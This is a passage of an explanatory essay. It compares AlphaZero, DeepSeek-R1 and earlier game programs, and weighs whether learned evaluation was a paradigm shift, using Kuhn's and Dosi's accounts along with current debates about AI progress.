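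R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Its answers also became much longer as it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. It wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, compared with the 44 million games AlphaZero played to learn chess.

AlphaZero and R1-Zero both learned from results that a computer could check, without needing examples of how to get them. Unlike AlphaZero, though, R1-Zero had no opponent, and its questions did not become harder as it improved. Its reward also applied to the whole answer, including any useless or mistaken steps on the way to a right result. AlphaGo's self-play policy learned from whole games in the same crude way, whereas AlphaZero's search gave its network a separate correction for every move.

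The starting points also differed greatly. A network with random weights can learn Go from self-play because one side wins every game, however badly both play. A language model with random weights would produce gibberish, get every answer wrong and receive no useful signal. Reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reinforce, and the language model could produce them because it had already learned from human text. This explanation fits DeepSeek's early experiments, in which models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed to improve meaningfully on AIME problems, while larger ones did. But a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics later responded well to the same kind of training, so size was not the only factor.

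The finished DeepSeek-R1 relied on people more than R1-Zero did. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and later added rewards based on preferences about helpfulness and safety. These steps made its answers easier to read and widened what it could do, but barely changed its AIME score of 79.8%.

DeepSeek also found that small models learned better from R1's answers than from their own trial and error. A model with 32 billion weights solved 47.0% of the AIME problems after its own reinforcement learning and 72.6% after learning from R1's answers. Stockfish's small network had also improved by learning from Leela's large one.

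### The tree search that DeepSeek abandoned

DeepSeek-R1 answers a question by writing one long line of reasoning. It may go back to correct a mistake or try something else, but it doesn't keep a tree of alternatives or count how often each has worked. It writes more for harder problems. On a set of competition questions, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

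DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search early in the project but dropped it, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons. Text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess, and when the researchers limited how many continuations the search could explore, the model tended to get stuck on poor solutions. The search also needed a value network to judge unfinished reasoning, and that network was hard to train. Without a reliable one, the network and the search could not keep improving each other as they do in AlphaZero.

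The paper says the failure does not rule out tree search for reasoning. It also gives few details about the attempt. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, notes that DeepSeek does not say whether the attempt came before or after R1-Zero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the method in general.

Two other systems support that caution. AlphaProof successfully combined tree search with a language-trained network, but Lean gave it clear individual steps and immediately rejected the invalid ones. DeepSeek's model was writing ordinary text, where even defining a step is hard. *DeepSearch* (2025) did build tree search into the training of a reasoning model that writes ordinary text. The resulting model averaged 62.95% on a group of mathematics tests, a record for models with 1.5 billion weights, and used 5.7 times fewer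 GPU-hours. This result does not show whether the gain would hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

### Descent and resemblance

| System | Starts from | Search in training | Search when used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | Tree, using the rules | Tree, using the rules |
| MuZero | Random weights | Tree, using a learned model | Tree, using a learned model |
| Ataraxos | Random weights | None | Sampled continuations |
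| AlphaProof | Human text and proofs | Tree, using Lean | Tree, using Lean |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Human text | None | None |

MuZero and AlphaProof build directly on AlphaZero. Their papers describe them as extensions or adaptations of its method, and David Silver and Thomas Hubert worked on all three.

Ataraxos is a less clear case because it shares AlphaZero's general approach but few of its components. Sokota and colleagues cite TD-Gammon, AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and MuZero as earlier successes of combining reinforcement learning with search. But they took both their method for stable self-play and their form of search from their own earlier work on games with hidden information.

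DeepSeek-R1's connection to AlphaZero is mostly resemblance rather than direct influence. It was trained with a simplified version of PPO, a general reinforcement-learning algorithm already widely used for language models. It learned from results that a computer can check, but TD-Gammon had done that in the early 1990s, long before AlphaZero. According to the R1 paper, AlphaGo and AlphaZero did inspire DeepSeek's attempt at tree search, which it abandoned.

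## The arguments for and against calling it a paradigm shift

People who disagree about the change from Deep Blue to AlphaZero often have different parts of the programs in mind. This table compares six programs part by part, in order of date:

| Program | Source of evaluation | Search during play | Learned from human games | Rules supplied | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1991–95) | Self-play, with handcrafted inputs | One or two plies | No | Yes | Backgammon |
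| Deep Blue (1997) | People, with some automatic tuning | Alpha-beta | In part | Yes | Chess |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Self-play and rollouts, building on human games | Monte Carlo | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play | Monte Carlo | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017–18) | Self-play | Monte Carlo | No | Yes | Chess, shogi and Go |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | Scores from Leela's network | Alpha-beta | No | Yes | Chess |

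All six programs have the exact rules, look at least one move ahead and score the positions they reach. They differ in the other columns, but none of those divides the programs into an old era and a new one. TD-Gammon learned by self-play, without human games, 26 years before AlphaGo Zero. Deep Blue and the strongest engine of 2026 both use alpha-beta search. Only AlphaZero plays more than one game, and it needs a separate network for each. Anyone who calls this a paradigm shift therefore has to explain which column matters and why.

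### Kuhn's scientific revolutions

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made the word "paradigm" famous in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought scientists mostly do "normal science", in which they use the theories, instruments and values their field shares to work on puzzles they expect to solve.

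This consensus rests on exemplars, achievements such as Newton's *Principia* that everyone in the field treats as models of good work. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and how to solve them, and scientists can compare their solutions with it. Kuhn used "paradigm" for both these exemplars and the whole set of shared commitments, and critics complained that he used it in many other ways too.

Scientists usually ignore anomalies, the puzzles they repeatedly fail to solve, or explain them away. But if enough serious ones pile up, the field loses confidence in its methods, which Kuhn called a crisis. The crisis ends in a revolution if a rival paradigm takes over. The rival has to solve most of the troublesome puzzles and keep much of the old paradigm's ability to solve others, though scientists may lose some of their old explanations.

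After a paradigm shift, scientists may also judge theories differently. Many people in the seventeenth century thought Newton's account of gravity was poor because it had bodies acting on each other at a distance with no mechanism. Once Newton's theory was accepted, nobody objected that Coulomb's law of electric force also lacked a mechanism. Physicists even counted its resemblance to Newton's law in its favour.

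### Dosi's technological paradigms

Game programs are things people build, so an account of engineering may fit them better than an account of science. The economist Giovanni Dosi proposed such an account, by analogy with Kuhn, in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He and Nelson later restated it in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (2009).

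In their account, engineers in a field share a view of which problems matter, which principles and materials to use, and what counts as an improvement. Progress therefore tends to follow a path, or trajectory, for years. When the paradigm changes, engineers try to improve different things. Designers of electronic valves worked on heat loss, the quality of the vacuum, size and reliability. With transistors, heat loss mattered less and size mattered far more.

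Dosi and Nelson call progress along an existing trajectory "normal", no matter how large or fast it is. They reserve "radical innovation" for changes of paradigm. This definition doesn't require a crisis, so engineers can change paradigm while the old technology is still working well.

### Five tests

Kuhn and Dosi suggest five questions to ask about the programs in the table:

- **Model:** Did other developers copy one achievement as their example?
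- **Crisis:** Had the old method got stuck on problems that its users expected it to solve?
- **Standards:** Did people begin to judge programs differently?
- **Direction:** Did developers begin trying to improve different things?
- **Replacement:** Did the new method drive out the old one, and did people lose anything as a result?

AlphaGo and its successors clearly became models for other programs. ChessBase reported in 2017 that top Go programs such as Crazy Stone had added deep learning within a couple of months of DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo and had gained hundreds of Elo points. Leela Zero, Leela Chess Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo then used their own versions of DeepMind's later training loop. TD-Gammon has a better claim to originality, but when researchers copied its method in chess and Go, the results were disappointing.

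The crisis test has different results for Go and chess. Go programs built like chess programs had stayed at amateur level for decades, which looks much like a crisis. But Monte Carlo tree search ended it in 2006, ten years before AlphaGo, and neural networks later overcame a second barrier, between strong amateur and professional play. Chess had no crisis. Stockfish was already far better than any human, and its developers kept improving it with handcrafted evaluation after it lost to AlphaZero.

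AI researchers' standards changed, and they began to care about how little human knowledge a program needed as well as how well it played. DeepMind's 2017 paper, as ChessBase quotes it, named chess programming techniques that would probably have made AlphaZero stronger, but DeepMind left them out to concentrate on "a pure self-play reinforcement learning approach". Deep Blue's team wanted to beat Kasparov, so it would have had no reason to leave out techniques that made its program stronger. Engine championships did not change their standard, and the title still goes to the program that wins the most points.

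The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five qualities that Kuhn thought scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He held that no rule settles how to weigh them against one another. Similarly, whether you prefer Stockfish for its playing strength or AlphaZero for its scope depends on which quality you care about more.

The strongest evidence for a paradigm shift is that developers changed what they tried to improve. From ChipTest to Deep Blue, the team added chips, speed and chess features. Silver and colleagues focused instead on training, and AlphaZero searched about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. In 2020, Stockfish's developers also gave up about half their engine's speed for a better evaluation. They now work on networks and training data, but they also still refine the search, so only part of their work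 has changed direction.

Learned methods replaced the most older techniques in Go, where the leading programs dropped both handcrafted evaluation and random rollouts. In chess, handcrafted evaluation disappeared but alpha-beta search remained. Dosi and Nelson observe that some innovations destroy the value of established firms' skills. Skill in writing evaluation rules lost its value this way, but Stockfish's developers also knew a great deal about search and testing, and they kept winning.

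Learned methods also brought a loss in Kuhn's sense, because developers can no longer find and rewrite the rule behind a mistake the way Deep Blue's team could.

By these tests, Go went through a paradigm shift, although it took two steps. Chess also went through one in how programs evaluate positions, but it didn't begin with a crisis.

### The case for a break

Silver and colleagues made the case for a break with earlier methods in their 2018 paper on AlphaZero. In their account, a neural network replaced handcrafted evaluation and move-ordering rules, reinforcement learning replaced human experts' refinements, and a general tree search replaced alpha-beta search and its many adaptations to chess. They stressed that the same algorithm also beat the best shogi program. In their view, the results called into question "the widely held belief" that alpha-beta search was inherently better for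 these games.

The best reply is that chess programmers kept learned evaluation but combined it with alpha-beta search, which produced a stronger engine than Leela, a program that followed AlphaZero's whole design. ChessBase had already asked in 2017 whether the old and new techniques might work better together. So the paper was right about evaluation, but the doubts it raised about alpha-beta look premature for chess.

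In a December 2017 talk, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the researchers first got a program to play at the highest level, then removed as much built-in knowledge as they could without losing that level, according to Marcus (2018) in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and AlphaZero also stopped using Go's symmetries. This is a good argument that human knowledge of Go was dispensable, but a series of removals has no obvious point at which one paradigm ends and another begins. Most of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee had already come with AlphaGo Master, before DeepMind removed the human games.

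Kasparov welcomed AlphaZero in a 2018 *Science* essay, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*. The title compares chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is convenient and teaches them about other animals. He argued that ordinary programs reflect their programmers' priorities and prejudices, whereas AlphaZero programs itself, so its style reflects the truth about chess. He was also pleased that its style was open and dynamic, like his own.

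Later experiments suggest that "truth" is too strong a word, because a program that learns from its own games avoids its programmers' biases but can develop others. Two of four AlphaZero training runs came to favor one reply in the Ruy Lopez and two favored another, so chance in training affects a program's style. Through self-play, strong Go programs also learned to misjudge rings of stones.

### The case for continuity

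Nearly every part of AlphaZero has an older version. Shannon proposed searching only promising moves in 1950, Samuel's checkers program played against itself later that decade, and TD-Gammon trained a neural network by self-play in the early 1990s. Silver and colleagues acknowledge some of this history in their paper, citing Samuel and Tesauro when they describe programs that learn from first principles as a long-standing ambition.

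However, a method built from old parts can still be a new paradigm. Kuhn's exemplars are achievements that show a field how to solve important problems, and making known ideas work together can be such an achievement. When Baxter and colleagues tried TD-Gammon's kind of learning in chess, they needed sensible starting values for the pieces and a weighted sum instead of a neural network. AlphaZero needed neither because it had a better training loop and far more computing power. People who argue for continuity tend to emphasise the computing power.

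*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known version of that argument. Richard Sutton, who developed the learning method behind TD-Gammon, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power are the most effective in the end. He argued that researchers keep building in their own understanding of a problem because it helps at first and they find it satisfying, but the gains level off and methods that rely on more computation overtake theirs.

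Sutton counts both chess and Go as examples. In 1997 deep search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use the special structure of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with self-play learning added to search. Sutton considers search and learning the two main ways to use large amounts of computation. From this point of view, Deep Blue and AlphaZero belong in the same category, and the programs that relied on human understanding belong in a different one.

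Deep Blue was less clearly a victory for search than Sutton suggests. It also depended on thousands of handcrafted patterns, and its designers worked mostly on chess knowledge between the two matches.

His argument can even support the case for a paradigm shift. He says that progress eventually arrives through "an opposing approach", which resembles one paradigm defeating another. He also concedes that learning played little part in Deep Blue's victory. More computing power helped both machines, but Deep Blue used it during the game to search more positions, while AlphaZero used most of it before the match to learn how to judge them. Computing power can therefore have driven progress in both cases even if the way programmers used it changed.

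### How much did people build in?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. He argued that its success was evidence for building the right things into a system.

He describes what a system can do as depending on four quantities:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in representations, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k*, and hardly any *a*. AlphaGo Zero had plenty of all three. DeepMind's programmers supplied the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board, the rules and the use of symmetry. They also knew a lot about the problem, as ten of the AlphaGo Zero paper's seventeen authors had worked on the original AlphaGo, and one of the seventeen was Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten.

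Marcus compares this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, which had no tree search and no built-in rules. He guesses that DeepMind tried that program on Go and that it failed. If it couldn't learn Go well, the structure DeepMind added must account for some of AlphaGo Zero's strength.

He also points out how specific this structure was. Without new training or programming, AlphaGo Zero could not play on a board of another size, try to lose on purpose or say whether the position was symmetrical, all of which a person who knows Go can do.

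Researchers have since removed several of the parts on his list:

| Built-in part | What happened when researchers removed it |
|---|---|
| Use of Go's symmetries | AlphaZero did without it and beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero |
| Rules during search | MuZero learned a substitute and matched AlphaZero |
| Convolution | Leela and KataGo switched to transformers and became stronger |
| Tree search during play | AlphaGo Zero lost about 2,000 Elo points |

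The first three results weaken Marcus's case. He had expected that a system that played both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's programs had. MuZero played both with a learned model in place of the rules, although it kept AlphaZero's tree search. Marcus had also written that he would be astonished if a Go program learned as well in a similar time without convolution "or something doing similar work". KataGo's transformers don't quite settle the question, because the comparison of their playing strength doesn't control for training time.

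Tree search is much better evidence for Marcus's argument, since even the networks that play well without it learned from programs that used it. He saw AlphaGo Zero as close to the kind of system he had been recommending, a hybrid of neural networks and older techniques.

Marcus's argument has little bearing on the comparison with Deep Blue, which also had built-in rules and search, plus an evaluation function that people had spent years writing. In the terms of his formula, both programs relied heavily on built-in algorithms and representations, but AlphaZero had much less built-in knowledge and much more experience. Marcus refuted the claim that AlphaZero started from nothing, but it still started with far less knowledge of chess than Deep Blue had.

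### A new method or a jump in strength?

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating two separate changes as one. A program can become much stronger without a new method, and a new method can bring only a modest gain:

| Change | New method? | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 version of Crafty, from a 1995 PC to a modern one | No | about 615 |
| Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 11 | No, still handcrafted | about 150 |
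| Stockfish with a neural network instead of without, 2020 | Yes, in evaluation | about 90 |
| AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master | Yes, search now trained the network | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero | Partly, no human games or rollouts | 327 |

Points in Go and chess aren't equivalent, and these figures come from different kinds of tests. Even so, the smallest gain in the table came from the change that most altered how chess programmers work. In Dosi and Nelson's terms, Crafty's 615-point gain was normal progress, while Stockfish's 90-point gain was part of a radical innovation.

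Deep Blue and AlphaZero were two steps in a long rise in playing strength, but their developers did different work, so a list of ratings can't settle whether there was a paradigm shift.

The two sides still disagree about what qualifies as a paradigm shift. One disagreement is over whether to judge the programs by their individual parts, which are old, or by the way AlphaGo Zero combined them, which is new. Another is over whose practice counts, since chess programmers kept their search and replaced their evaluation function, while Go programmers replaced nearly everything. Further experiments on AlphaZero would not resolve either disagreement, because both sides can accept the same facts.

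### Does the claim extend to today's AI?

Calling the present a new paradigm in AI capability is a much larger claim than calling learned evaluation a new paradigm in board games. Dosi and Nelson distinguish two sizes of paradigm. Their own examples are single technologies, such as the semiconductor or the internal combustion engine. Other economists use the term "techno-economic paradigms" for constellations of technologies, such as electricity or computing. Learned evaluation is a paradigm of the smaller kind. To claim the larger kind, one would have to show that the same method is behind what AI can do elsewhere.

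The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that there is any such common technology. She argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since the 1950s, and that it covers unrelated technologies, such as chess and Go programs, translation software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. If she is right, we can learn nothing about AI in general from a verdict on game programs. But "unrelated" is too strong. Leela's developers adopted the attention mechanism from language models, and AlphaProof combines a network trained on text with a search descended from AlphaZero's. The technologies share enough parts that it makes sense to ask which parts matter most.

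In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argue that AI systems trained on human data can't get far beyond what people already know. They argue that the next large advances will come from systems that learn mainly from their own experience. In their account, programs like AlphaZero already learned this way, but only in simulated worlds with clear rules. Language models then became far more general by learning from human text, but this approach lost AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. Silver and Sutton want to combine the two strengths, and they cite AlphaProof as an early success.

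The rival view is that learning from human text was the larger break. AlphaZero's most striking feature was that it learned without human examples, and language models depend on them more than any game program did. Even AlphaProof started from a network trained on human text. Pretraining on text also produced a single network that can attempt tasks in many subjects, whereas AlphaZero's chess network can't accept a Go position as input. Without pretraining, a language model would produce no right answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

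Silver and Sutton's side can reply that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, after pretraining, became far better at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning alone. But that doesn't show that experience matters more than text, because the model needed both. Pretraining seems to better explain the breadth of today's systems. AlphaZero's influence is easier to see in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

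That limit is important to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their own early tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

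You would expect a gap like this if computer-checkable rewards drove much of the recent progress. Go is an extreme case of a checkable task because its rules determine who won, while no comparable rules determine whether a research paper is worth reading. But the gap doesn't prove that explanation, because open-ended tasks are also longer and messier. A few rejected papers are also too little evidence to tell how fast the gap is growing.

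To deal with unclear results, Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. These measurements would let a system learn where nobody can write a program to check the answer, but they are slower and less reliable than the result of a game. A tutor's students may take an exam once a year, and their marks depend on many things besides the tutor.

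A paradigm shift in AI would not by itself determine how much AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which they consider transformative. Electricity is also a standard example of a techno-economic paradigm, so AI can consistently be called both a new paradigm and a normal technology.

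The dispute over today's AI, unlike the one over AlphaZero, depends partly on results that nobody has yet. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If systems trained mostly on checkable tasks begin to produce research that expert reviewers accept, Silver and Sutton's case will look much stronger. If improvement is limited to mathematics, programming and similar fields, AlphaZero's method will look more like a powerful tool for a particular kind of problem.
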